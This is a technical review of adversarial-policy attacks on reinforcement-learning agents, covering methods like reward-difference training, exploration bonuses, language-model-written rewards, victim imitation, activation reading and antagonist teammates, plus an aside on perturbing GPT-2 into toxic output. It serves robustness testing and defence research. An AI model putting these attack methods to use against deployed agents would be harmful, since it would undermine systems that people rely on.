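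These results also put a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because if one adversary wins 86% of games, the worst-case opponent must win at least that often. The victim and its training partner had therefore not reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own. We learn much less from a failed attack, because PPO may have missed a winning policy. More thorough methods take more computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one, ISMCTS-BR, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search to find the best response to a given agent.

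### Games that are not zero-sum

Guo and colleagues point out that most games are not zero-sum, so an adversary can increase its own reward without reducing the victim's. In StarCraft II, for example, agents often receive extra reward for gathering resources. An adversary trained on this reward can do well by gathering resources and leaving the victim alone.

Their solution is to maximise the difference between the two players' expected rewards:

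$$\max_\psi \big(V_\psi^{\text{adv}} - V_\psi^{\text{vic}}\big)$$

The attacker knows the victim's rewards but not its observations, so it trains a network to estimate the victim's future reward from the adversary's observations. This is possible because the victim's policy is fixed.

The sumo games show what the new objective changes. Guo and colleagues used the original rule, by which a player that falls out of the arena without touching its opponent earns a draw. Leaving aside smaller rewards during play, the results are worth:

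| Result for the adversary | Adversary's reward | Victim's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

An adversary trained to maximise the difference between its reward and the victim's has a reason to prefer a draw to a loss, which an adversary maximising only its own reward lacks. In Sumo Ants, the adversary trained on the difference learned to jump out of the arena and avoided losing in about 88% of games. The result was almost the same when the victim couldn't see the adversary, so this attack exploits the rules and reveals nothing about the victim's policy. A tester who got this result should fix the game before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

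The table below compares the new attack with the original one. The first column of figures gives the average increase in win rate over six runs, except for Sumo Ants, where it counts draws as well as wins. The other two columns give the combined wins and draws for the strongest of the six adversaries.

| Game | Average increase, in percentage points | Strongest adversary, original attack | Strongest adversary, new attack |
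|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 8 | 83% | 91% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 24 | 84% | 89% |
| Sumo Humans | 15 | 93% | 94% |
| Sumo Ants | 38 | 61% | 89% |
| StarCraft II | 57 | 64% | 98% |

In the three humanoid games, the new attack mostly made training more reliable, so a tester who can do several runs and keep the best adversary loses little by using the original attack. The large gains were in StarCraft II and in Sumo Ants, where they came from the draw rule.

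In Guo and colleagues' StarCraft II experiments, the highest average win rate was 98% for the new attack and 31% for the original. The victim was a strong agent for the small map they used, and had beaten each of the game's rule-based bots at least 94% of the time. But their version of the original attack trained the adversary on the game's own reward, which includes extra rewards for kills and resources, while the method Gleave and colleagues describe uses only the result of each game. When Guo and colleagues removed the extra rewards, the original attack also reached about 98%.

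The new objective therefore isn't necessary to beat this victim. It corrects for a reward that a tester could have replaced at the outset. Its real advantage is speed, since it needed about half as many training iterations with the extra rewards as either attack needed without them. A tester who can't see the victim's rewards can train on wins and losses and accept the slower training. (Guo and colleagues say that the MuJoCo games can't be made zero-sum in this way, because agents wouldn't learn to stand or run without the extra rewards. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries trained on results alone in the same games and won without doing either.)

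In StarCraft II, an adversary trained only to minimise the victim's reward never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of the map, and by the time the adversary arrives, the victim has an army. The adversary must first build up its own forces, which training on the victim's reward alone does little to encourage. In the sumo games, where the players meet at once, minimising the victim's reward kept the victim from winning about as well as the full objective did.

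Guo and colleagues also developed a new update rule, designed so that the difference in reward never falls from one policy to the next. A simpler method should work as well. The difference between the two expected rewards equals the expected total of a single reward, $r^{\text{adv}} - r^{\text{vic}}$, so a tester can train on it with ordinary PPO. That would also avoid a problem in the printed formula, which applies PPO's limit on updates to the victim's term the wrong way round and leaves changes that hurt the victim unlimited.

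Blinding the victim helped it less in StarCraft II than in the humanoid games. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim's win rate rose from 26% to 98%. In StarCraft II, the share of games that the victim won or drew rose only from 2% to 24%. The adversary still won most games against a victim that couldn't see it, so some of its success probably came from playing well. The adversary from the original attack depended more on being seen, and a blinded victim won or drew 98% of games against it.

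Retraining also gave better results than in the earlier work. Guo and colleagues mixed games against the new adversary with normal games, and the retrained StarCraft II victim avoided defeat against that adversary 89% of the time without losing its skill against another normal agent. A victim retrained against the weaker, original adversary avoided defeat against the new one in only 4% of games. These tests used existing adversaries, and given Gleave and colleagues' experience, the retrained victims should also be tested against new adversaries trained against them.

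Another experiment used a victim that switched at random between two policies from one game to the next. In Kick and Defend, an adversary trained against this victim still won about 80% of games, so this kind of switching is a weak defence. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also attacks agents in games that are not zero-sum, but trains a second network to imitate the victim.

### What later attacks changed

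Later researchers kept the victim frozen and changed how the adversary explores, how much it controls, what it sees or what reward it receives. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* introduces IMAP, which adds exploration bonuses. Liu and colleagues limit the attacker's control of the opponent. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) consider teams of attackers that see only part of the game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* describes ARCS, which uses a language model to write the adversary's reward.

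| Attack | What the attacker needs to see during training | What the adversary maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | The opponent's view of the game, and who wins | Wins |
| Reward difference | The same, plus both players' rewards | Its own reward minus the victim's |
| IMAP | The state of both agents, and who wins | Wins, plus a bonus for exploring |
| Partial control | The game state and the victim's reward | The victim's loss of reward, while controlling only some of the opponent's steps |
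| SUB-PLAY | A partial view for each attacking agent, its reward and the number of victims | The attacking team's reward |
| ARCS | Both agents' observations, and the victim's actions and rewards | A reward written by a language model, plus a bonus in critical states |

### Rewarding exploration

With only a win or loss to learn from, an adversary can settle on the first trick that works. IMAP adds a bonus $B$ for exploring, with a weight $\tau$:

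$$\max_\psi \; \big(-\Pr_\psi[\text{victim wins}] + \tau B(\psi)\big)$$

The bonus has four versions. The first rewards the adversary for visiting many different states, and the second for reaching states unlike any seen earlier in training. The third rewards it for drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state, and the fourth for behaving differently from its own past policies. The method measures how new a state is by its distance from similar states in the training record. It also adjusts $\tau$ automatically, lowering it when the attack starts to do worse, so that exploring doesn't keep the adversary from winning.

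In the two-player games, the adversary received the second bonus, for reaching new states. It won 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 59.64% for a rerun of the original attack. In Kick and Defend, it won 56.96%, compared with 47.02% for the rerun. The rerun's 47.02% is no better than the best results of limp and random goalkeepers in Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

The bonus has two parts, one for new states of the adversary's body and one for new states of the victim's. When the researchers removed the victim's part, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell back to about 60%. With only the victim's part, the attack still worked well. The paper concludes that the adversary's part is the critical one, but by its own formula these results indicate that the victim's part is. An adversary seems to gain more from pushing the victim into unfamiliar positions than from trying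 new positions itself.

The new adversary learns to intercept the runner and knock it over, as a normal blocker should, instead of collapsing on the ground. This is a stronger attack if the goal is to measure how often the runner can lose. It may be less useful for finding strange weaknesses, since part of the higher win rate could come from better blocking. The masking test would help to separate wins due to better blocking from wins due to such weaknesses.

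The paper also tests IMAP on single agents, including simulated walking robots with defences against small changes to their observations. In these tests, the attacker adds small perturbations directly to the agent's observations, so the results don't show that the same defences fail against natural attacks.

### Partial control and a matching defence

An adversary that lies down in front of a runner is easy to spot. The partial control that Liu and colleagues study should look more natural, since the attacker acts on only a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps. They prove that such an attack can't move the game too far from normal. If one compares how often each state occurs with and without the attack, the total difference is at most

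$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This difference cannot exceed 2, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is informative only if the attacker controls about 1% of steps or fewer.

The experiments are more persuasive. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, an attacker with 20% control changed the victim's observations much less than one with full control and the same win rate. The best attack with full control must still be at least as strong as the best with partial control, because an attacker with full control could always copy one with partial control. More usefully, the experiments show that an attacker whose behaviour looks fairly ordinary can reach a win rate that normally comes with bizarre behaviour, so a developer who relies on spotting odd opponents could miss it.

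Liu and colleagues pair the attack with a defence that trains the victim and attacker together. If both learn at the same speed, they can cycle through strategies without the victim becoming more robust. The defence therefore makes the attacker learn much faster, so each update to the victim responds to something close to the worst attacker it could face. This makes the victim less likely to overfit to one adversary.

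They prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the lowest possible value. The number of steps required grows polynomially with $1/\delta$, the numbers of states and actions, the length of the game and the difficulty of exploring it. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, not neural networks. It also requires very small learning rates, proportional to $\delta^8$ for the victim and $\delta^4$ for the attacker. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker would learn about 10,000 times as fast as the victim, ignoring constant factors.

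In practice, a less extreme ratio worked. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, victims that learned slowly enough relative to the attacker came close to the results of training against an exact worst-case opponent. In RoboSumo, Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished victims, the test that the fine-tuned runners had failed. Victims trained with the new method held up better against these attackers than victims trained by ordinary self-play, against a mixture of past opponents, or by adversarial training at a single speed.

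Training against an attacker that keeps learning has also helped language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers.

### Attackers that see only part of the game

SUB-PLAY is for contests between two teams, such as groups of drones, in which the victims' policies are frozen. The victims see the whole state, but the attackers see only part of it, because an obstacle may hide a victim, a victim may be out of sensor range, or the rules may keep part of the game private. The attackers know how many victims there are and can play against them, but know nothing about their policies.

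A single policy may train poorly because the attacker's view keeps changing, so Ma and colleagues train several. Against $N$ victims, each attacking agent learns $N+1$ policies, one for each number of victims it might see, from zero to $N$. During an attack, the agent counts the victims in view and switches to the matching policy.

Some of these situations are rare, so their policies would have too little experience to learn from. For example, an attacker might seldom see all three victims at once. SUB-PLAY therefore shares experience between neighbouring situations, so the policy for three visible victims also learns from some moments when only two were visible.

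Ma and colleagues report that SUB-PLAY did better than the original attack in two team games, Predator-prey and World Communication, under all three kinds of limited view. It works with algorithms that train each agent separately and algorithms that train a team together. The method is limited because it relies on the number of visible victims, which leaves out which ones they are and what they were doing a moment ago. Giving the attackers a memory would be another way to handle missing information.

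They also tried three defences. Retraining against the adversary was not enough, and fine-tuning the victims or having them draw on several policies reduced the damage only moderately. They suggest updating policies regularly and using a more varied set. Regular updates would give an attacker less time to train against each version, but each version would still be open to attack while in use.

### Rewards written by a language model

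ARCS fits the adversary's reward to a particular victim by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write four reward functions. An adversary trains briefly with each one, GPT-4o picks the best from the training results, and the next round builds on that choice. Four rounds were enough, with 32 calls to GPT-4o in total.

A second stage focuses on critical states, where a mistake by the victim does the most damage. A separate network learns to find them by replacing the victim's action with a random one at selected steps and measuring how much the victim's reward falls. In these states, the adversary receives a bonus for causing a large change in the victim's action with only a small change in the victim's observation.

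The table gives the success rates of four attacks in three MuJoCo games and three highway driving tasks.

| Task | Original attack | Reward difference | Language-model reward | Language-model reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway merge | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
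| Highway exit | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway cut-in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the improvement over the original attack comes from the reward. The critical-state stage adds 3 to 7 percentage points to the language-model attack and 4 to 8 to the two older attacks, so a tester could add this stage to an existing attack without using a language model.

The rewards that GPT-4o wrote are only partly adversarial. In Sumo Humans, the adversary earns reward for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, which are all good wrestling skills. The weight on aggression increases as its win rate rises. As with IMAP, a higher win rate may partly reflect better play, so the reward's success doesn't show that GPT-4o had identified a weakness specific to this victim.

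The paper calls its attack black-box because the attacker can't read the victim's network or interfere with its observations and actions. But the attacker does see the victim's observations, and the search for critical states overrides the victim's actions during training. A tester with a simulator can do this easily, but an outsider who can only play against the victim can't. Building the adversary therefore takes more control than the term "black-box" implies, although the attack is still natural because the finished adversary acts through ordinary moves.

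In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), by contrast, a learned adversary removes some of the actions available to a self-play agent in small poker games. This is a perturbation attack because the adversary interferes with the victim's actions, although it learns in much the same way as an opponent trained against a fixed agent. In one version of Leduc poker, the attack lowered the victim's average reward from −0.06 to −1.9.

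## Using an agent's internal workings to attack it

A tester who can only run the victim has to find its weaknesses by trial and error. More access might make this quicker, or expose weaknesses that trial and error misses. Wu and colleagues give the attacker the victim's observations and actions, which it uses to build an imitation of the victim's network. Casper and colleagues let the attacker read the victim's activations during play. Both groups compare their attack with a query-only attack in the same game, so their results measure how much the extra access helps.

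### Imitating the victim

Wu and colleagues build on the original attack, which trains an adversary with PPO, by also training the adversary to make the victim change its actions. They reason that self-play has taught the victim the best action in most situations, so a large change should usually be for the worse.

To train for this, the adversary needs to predict how the victim would respond to a move that hasn't been made yet. The attacker can't read the victim's network, so it trains two networks on recorded games. The first, $H$, predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The second, $F$, imitates the victim's policy by predicting its action from its observation. Both networks train on new games at every iteration because the adversary's behaviour keeps changing.

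The term added to the PPO objective is

$$L_{ad} = \big\|F(\hat{o}) - a_v\big\|_1 - \big\|\hat{o} - o_v\big\|_1$$

Here $o_v$ and $a_v$ are what the victim observed and did at the next step of the recorded game. $\hat{o}$ is what $H$ predicts the victim would have observed if the adversary's updated policy had chosen the move, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The first part rewards the adversary for changing the victim's action, and the second penalises it for changing the victim's observation. The ideal move is therefore a small shift of a limb that makes the victim act quite differently.

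Such a move can work only when the victim's action depends on what the adversary is doing. To estimate when it does, Wu and colleagues measure how sensitive the output of $F$ is to each number in the victim's observation. They then keep only the numbers that describe the adversary, scale each by its sensitivity, set the rest to zero, and check how far the predicted action moves:

$$I = \big\|F(o) - F(o \odot \tilde{g} \odot M)\big\|_\infty, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + I}$$

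Here $\tilde{g}$ holds the sensitivities, $M$ is 1 for numbers that describe the adversary and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any part of the action. If the adversary's numbers alone produce nearly the same action, $I$ is small and $\lambda$ is close to 1. For example, an $I$ of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8, and an $I$ of 3 gives 0.25. The method then rescales these weights, and the adversary trains to maximise $L_{PPO} + \lambda L_{ad}$.

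The reasoning has a weak point because the recorded action $a_v$ comes from a game against the previous version of the adversary. Once the adversary is winning, $a_v$ may already be a mistake, in which case changing it could help the victim. The reward for winning has to correct for this.

### What the imitation was worth

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated game of Pong, training eight adversaries with each method. The victims in both games had trained by self-play. The table gives approximate averages.

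| | You Shall Not Pass | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, original attack | 50% | 90% |
| Win rate, attack with imitation | 60% | 100% |
| Steps to reach a 50% win rate, original attack | 20 million | 1.3 million |
| Steps to reach a 50% win rate, attack with imitation | 11 million | 1.0 million |

In You Shall Not Pass, pushing the victim to act differently helped only when computed sensitivities set the timing. When Wu and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the adversary won about 50% of games, no more than with the original attack. It won about 60% with each of three ways of computing the sensitivities, while random sensitivities reduced its wins to about 40%.

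They also replaced $F$ with the victim's real policy network. In both games, the win rate stayed about the same, so the real weights added almost nothing once the attacker had an imitation. However, these victims were easy to imitate because each had two small hidden layers and no memory. An imitation of a larger network, or of one that remembers earlier steps, might be much less accurate, and the real weights could then help more.

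Imitating the victim also requires access to its observations and actions. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim's observation has 380 numbers, including the contact forces on its own joints, and its action has 17 control signals. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker can know these because both players observe the same environment and the victim's movements are visible. That is plausible for Pong, where an observation has 13 numbers, but someone watching a humanoid robot would see its movements, not its control signals or contact forces. Wu and colleagues concede that the attack becomes harder if the attacker has to infer this information.

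A gain of ten percentage points is also small compared with the gap between the original attack's average and best runs, which was more than 30 points when Guo and colleagues repeated the attack. A tester who can do several runs may gain more by keeping the best adversary than by building an imitation. The imitation attack varied less from run to run, so it is most useful to someone who can do only one or two.

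*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* calls the benefit of imitating the victim marginal. Its own exploration bonus, which requires no copy of the victim, added 24 percentage points in the same game. The two gains come from different reruns, but they suggest that better exploration helps at least as much as a model of the victim.

*Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas. The attacker trains a network to imitate the victim's value function instead of its policy, learning it from the victim's rewards as Guo and colleagues do. Another network is trained to predict the output of a fixed network from the activations in a hidden layer of the imitation. The adversary gets a larger exploration bonus where the prediction is poor, which is usually in situations it has seldom encountered.

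Using the victim's hidden layer instead of the raw game state raised the average win rate by 5.8%, which is the part of the gain that comes from information about the victim. The whole method beat the reward-difference attack of Guo and colleagues by 7.3% on average, and by 24% in Run-To-Goal-Ant, a race between four-legged robots. Hiding the adversary from the victim was also less effective as a defence against this attack. Gong and colleagues count that as a strength, but it may mean more of the wins came from ordinary good play.

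### Correcting the survey's entry

Standen and colleagues list the attack by Wu and colleagues as "white-box" and "untargeted". But Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's network, so "white-box" fits only their control experiment, which used the real network instead of the imitation.

The label "untargeted" fits only the added term, $L_{ad}$, which rewards any change in the victim's actions. The adversary also maximises its own reward for winning, and setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves the original attack, which the survey lists as reward-based. A more accurate entry would be "black-box, using the victim's observations and actions" for information and "reward-based, with an untargeted extra term" for the objective. The survey's other entries for this attack, PPO and an MDP, are correct.

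### Reading the victim's activations

The attack by Casper and colleagues is white-box. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), a later version of their paper on white-box adversarial policies, describes it most fully. At every step, the adversary runs the victim's network on the current state and adds some of what the network computes to its own observation. It doesn't use the victim's gradients, and it affects the game only through ordinary moves, so the situations it creates are natural adversarial examples.

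The game was Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of 11. Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, the first 25 million against a rule-based bot and the rest against another trained agent. They then trained four types of adversary, also for 50 million steps. The last column of the table gives the probability that an adversary would lead the query-only adversary by at least as much as it did if the extra information made no difference.

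| Adversary | What it sees of the victim at each step | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only | Nothing | – |
| Action and value | The probability of each action, and the victim's estimate of its future reward | 0.006 |
| Activations | The last hidden layer of the network | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The action probabilities suggest what the victim will do next. The value estimate should help the adversary judge its own position, since the two sides have opposing goals. The activations were the most useful. Both types of adversary that saw them did as well after 5 million steps as the query-only adversary did after 50 million, and they still performed better at the end of training.

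The tenfold gain in speed is impressive, but the lead at the end needs a careful reading. As Casper and colleagues define the problem, both players observe the same state $s$, and the extra information $m(s)$ is calculated from that state. An adversary that sees only $s$ could in principle learn to calculate anything useful in $m(s)$ for itself. If $J$ is the adversary's expected reward, then

$$\max_{\psi} J\big[\psi(s, m(s))\big] = \max_{\psi'} J\big[\psi'(s)\big]$$

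The best possible attack is therefore equally strong with and without the activations. The query-only adversary was behind after 50 million steps either because it hadn't yet learned the best attack or because its network couldn't represent it. More training might have closed the gap.

This argument fails if the victim has a memory or sees something the adversary doesn't. Its activations then contain information the adversary lacks, and reading them can make the best attack stronger. But winning this way may not reveal a flaw in the victim. A poker agent's activations would probably reveal its cards, and an opponent who could read them would beat even a perfect player.

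The adversary could also have learned faster because the victim's activations gave it a useful summary of the pitch, regardless of whether they revealed any weaknesses. The victim's last hidden layer comes from a network already trained on football for 50 million steps, whereas the adversary has to learn to interpret the pitch from scratch, so any good summary might have helped. Casper and colleagues did not test this, but one could give the adversary the activations of a different football agent. If those worked nearly as well, a tester without access to the victim's internals could get most of the benefit from any trained agent for the same game.

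In a second experiment, adversaries made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce toxic text. Those with access to the model's activations were ahead after 90,000 training steps, but the others had caught up by 150,000. This was a perturbation attack, because all the adversaries altered the model's activations, so even the "black-box" ones needed write access to the inside of the network.

### Retraining against these attacks

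Wu and colleagues retrained their victims on games against the new adversary. The victims then won more than 95% of games against it, but the retrained runner in You Shall Not Pass won only 16% of games against a normal blocker, down from about half before retraining. The retrained Pong victim won 41% against a normal opponent, a much smaller drop if self-play had left the two players about equal. Wu and colleagues suspected that the victims did worse because none of the retraining games was against a normal opponent. Guo and colleagues later succeeded with a mixture of games, which supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues did not train fresh adversaries against the retrained victims, so the 95% win rate is weak evidence of robustness.

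Casper and colleagues tested whether adversaries that read an agent's activations are also more useful for training agents. They used simulated robots rather than the football agents. The robots learned to run while an adversary altered their actions, and the researchers then tested them without an adversary, in 64 combinations of changed mass and friction. The paper's two versions reach different conclusions.

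In the earlier version, Casper and colleagues report that training against white-box adversaries made the robots more robust. The table gives the average reward over the altered environments.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Query-only adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box adversaries | 1,019 | 716 |

White-box training has the highest average for both robots, but only one of its four leads, over query-only training in Hopper, is statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.009$). In the later version, which used a different training algorithm and more HalfCheetah agents, white-box training still beat training with no adversary ($p = 0.036$) but showed no sign of an advantage over query-only training. Casper and colleagues state there that they found no benefit from white-box access for this purpose, which is the better-supported conclusion.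 It concerns adversaries that alter a robot's actions, though, so the value of white-box opponents for retraining a football agent is still unknown.

### What each kind of access bought

The results differ enough between kinds of access that "white-box attacks are stronger" is a poor summary.

| Extra access | What the attacker gained | Where less access did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's observations and actions, for an imitation | About 10 percentage points in win rate, and 23% to 45% fewer steps to reach 50% | With a fixed weight on the added term |
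| Victim's real policy network in place of the imitation | Almost nothing | Both games tested |
| Victim's rewards, for an imitation of its value function | 5.8% in average win rate | – |
| Live activations in football | The same performance in a tenth of the steps, and a lead after 50 million | Possibly with longer training |
| Live activations in GPT-2 | Faster early training | After 150,000 steps |
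| Live activations in retraining | No clear gain | HalfCheetah, in the later version |

Recent studies that vary the attacker's access within one environment mostly concern perturbation attacks, where access to the agent's real network can matter a good deal. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests the same attacks on a D4PG agent with and without access to its policy. Every method sharply cut the agent's reward when it had access, but the attacks were less effective when they had to compute perturbations on a substitute policy. The paper attributes this to the substitute making decisions differently from the real agent and to the perturbations overfitting to the substitute.

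Wu and colleagues' adversary probably avoids this problem because it keeps playing against the real victim. If the imitation misleads it, it loses games and learns from the losses. A perturbation computed on a substitute isn't corrected in this way.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison for teams of agents. One attack uses the real policy to find the change in an observation that makes the best action least likely, and the other does the same using an imitation of the policy trained on 5,000 steps. *When Actions Disappear* varies the adversary's information within a single poker game, but the adversary there removes the victim's actions. For natural attacks, the experiments of 2021 and 2022 are still the most direct evidence.

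Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access may be insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their football results support the narrower claim that an auditor with a limited number of episodes can find a strong attack much sooner by reading activations. This matters when each episode runs on a physical robot or through a paid service, but much less when the auditor has a fast simulator. The company with the warehouse robot, for example, has little reason to press its supplier for the weights to improve on an imitation. If simulated episodes were slow or costly to run, it would do better to ask for a version of the sealed program that also outputs the controller's activations.

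## Replacing team members with antagonists

A team of agents can also fail because of one of its own members. A robot may break down, run faulty software or fall under an attacker's control, and teammates that have trained only with reliable partners may not cope. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, test for this by replacing some members with *antagonists*, which learn to minimize the team's reward.

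The Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) trains antagonists alongside a team that is still learning, so it doesn't need a frozen victim during training. A tester can later use the antagonists on other teams.

### Two versions of every agent

ARTS starts from a cooperative team of $N$ agents that share a reward $r_t$. It turns the team into two opposing sides. The *protagonists* still receive $r_t$, while the antagonists receive $-r_t$. Members of the same side cooperate with each other, but the contest between the sides is zero-sum. The *antagonist ratio* is the share of the team that has been replaced:

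$$R_{\text{ant}} = \frac{N_{\text{ant}}}{N}$$

Since any member might fail, training a separate set of antagonists for every combination would take a lot of computation. In a team of eight with a ratio of 0.5, each agent could face 35 different groups of four antagonists. ARTS instead keeps one protagonist policy and one antagonist policy for each position in the team, 16 in all, and mixes them at random. Only the antagonists can tell which agents are on which side, so the protagonists have to learn behaviour that works with both kinds of partner.

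Phan and colleagues tried this in a simulated factory, a 5 × 5 grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent must complete four tasks at the right machines and then leave by the exit. Two agents can share a place only at certain hubs, so they must avoid blocking each other. The team earns 1 for each finished task and 1 for each agent that leaves with its tasks done, and loses 0.1 per step for each agent that isn't finished.

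With four agents and a ratio of 0.5, one training episode goes as follows:

1. ARTS picks two of the four agents at random, say agents 2 and 4. There are six possible pairs.
2. Agents 2 and 4 use their antagonist policies, and agents 1 and 3 use their protagonist policies.
3. The four agents act for up to 50 steps. If one task gets done while all four agents are unfinished, the reward for that step is $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ for the protagonists and −0.6 for the antagonists.
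4. ARTS uses the recorded steps to improve a value function that both sides share.
5. It then updates the four policies that played. The antagonist policies for agents 1 and 3 and the protagonist policies for agents 2 and 4 stay as they were.

The next episode starts with a new draw. Over 5,000 episodes, each policy plays about 2,500 times.

The shared value function $Q_\omega(s, a)$ estimates the protagonists' future reward from the full state and the actions of all the agents. Training moves it towards

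$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q_\omega(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where a slightly older copy of $Q_\omega$ supplies the right-hand side to keep training stable. The antagonists' reward is the protagonists' with the sign reversed, so $-Q_\omega$ serves as their value function and one network is enough. Only training requires the full state. Each finished policy acts on its own agent's observations.

### Making the worst case cheap to compute

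The most extreme version of the problem leaves a single protagonist among $N-1$ antagonists. An older algorithm, Minimax-Q, trains an agent for such a contest by assuming that its opponents will always respond in the most harmful way:

$$V_{\text{minimax}} = r_t + \gamma \max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_{-i}} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the protagonist's action and $a_{-i}$ is the combined action of all the other agents. The minimum is the slowest part to compute. Each agent in the factory has six possible actions, so with seven antagonists there are $6^7 = 279{,}936$ combinations to check at every update.

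QMixMax, also by Phan and colleagues, avoids this search by training the antagonists with QMIX. QMIX builds the team's value so that it never falls when the value for one member rises. If each antagonist picks the action with the highest value for itself, the team therefore also gets its highest-valued combination. Finding it takes 7 × 6 = 42 comparisons, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the team. With $a^*_{-i}$ for the antagonists' chosen actions, the protagonist learns from

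$$V_{\text{QMixMax}} = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_i} Q_\omega(s_{t+1}, a_i, a^*_{-i})$$

(The printed versions of both formulas leave out $\gamma$ and use the current state where the next one belongs.)

This approximation errs in the protagonist's favour because the protagonist responds to one fixed set of antagonist moves, which may not be the most harmful. If $Q_\omega$ is accurate, the result is at least as high as the exact minimax value.

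### Testing with both pools frozen

To test a team, ARTS runs the same procedure without steps 4 and 5. The tester supplies the team and a pool of trained antagonists, sets the ratio, and records how well the remaining team members perform. Neither side learns during the test, so a poor result comes from the policies the tester supplied.

The tester mainly needs permission to replace some of the team's members, and can build the antagonists without having the team's weights or even running the team. The proportion of members replaced controls the difficulty of the test. Phan and colleagues stress that passing doesn't prove a team is free of flaws.

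They measure success by the share of protagonists that finish their tasks and leave. Total reward would be misleading, because a team with no antagonists will always earn more. They call one minus this share the *flaw probability*. A flaw probability of 0.67 means that, on average, 67% of the protagonists didn't finish. Despite the name, it isn't the chance that a test exposes a fault.

### What happened in the factory

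Phan and colleagues trained each version 50 times for 5,000 episodes, with teams of four and eight agents. In the smaller factory, the QMIX teams learned to finish nearly all their tasks, whether they trained without antagonists or with an antagonist ratio of 0.75. DQN, in which each agent learns separately, did much better with antagonists than without. In the larger factory, no agent finished its tasks when DQN was trained without antagonists.

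They then paired teams and antagonists from different training runs. For each combination of methods, they drew 50 pairs at random and ran 100 episodes per pair. When antagonists replaced three-quarters or more of a team that had trained without them, on average at most half of the remaining members completed their tasks and left. Teams that had trained at a ratio of 0.75 did much better.

In the eight-agent factory, these tougher teams, trained with antagonists, finished less often than cooperatively trained teams when their new partners were cooperative. Antagonists try to get close to protagonists and block their way, so the protagonists learn to avoid all other agents, including cooperative ones. Standen and colleagues list the effect of ARTS on performance as negative. That fits the results for these pairings but not for the DQN teams, which learned better with antagonists than without.

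The single protagonists trained by QMixMax and by an ordinary minimax method performed poorly in every test. They improved slightly faster than the others over the first 1,000 episodes, then got much worse after about 3,000. However, the antagonists from the same QMixMax runs were the most damaging in the four-agent factory.

| | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging antagonists | QMixMax | DQN, ratio 0.75 |
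| Their flaw probability | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Members they replaced | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Flaw probability with randomly acting replacements | At most 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Members the random agents replaced | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that trained antagonists find flaws more reliably than random replacements do. Their tests don't quite establish this, because the trained antagonists also replaced more of the team. A fair comparison would replace the same number of members with random agents. The comparison between kinds of trained antagonist is sounder. Each kind replaced three members in the four-agent factory, and in the larger factory the DQN antagonists did the most damage even though the QMixMax antagonists replaced seven members.

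The averages also include some very weak teams. Each average covers six kinds of protagonist, two of them from the minimax methods. In the larger factory, another was the DQN team that had never finished anything. If that team's flaw probability is taken as 1, the other five average about 0.65 against the DQN antagonists.

Some of the failures may also be uninformative about the team, because an antagonist that parks on the only conveyor belt to a machine will stop even a perfect protagonist.

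### Whether the antagonists transfer

The cross-tests suggest that antagonists are a transfer attack, contrary to the survey's table, because nearly every result in the table above comes from antagonists attacking a team they hadn't trained with. Even when the team and the antagonists came from the same method, the chance that they came from the same training run was only about 1 in 50. In many pairings the algorithms differed too, such as QMIX antagonists against a DQN team.

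This is a fairly easy kind of transfer, because the agents shared a factory, a reward and mostly the same network design. Phan and colleagues don't report how much damage the antagonists did to the team they had trained with, so we can't tell how much less effective they were against a new team. The entry should read "yes, between training runs and algorithms in the same environment".

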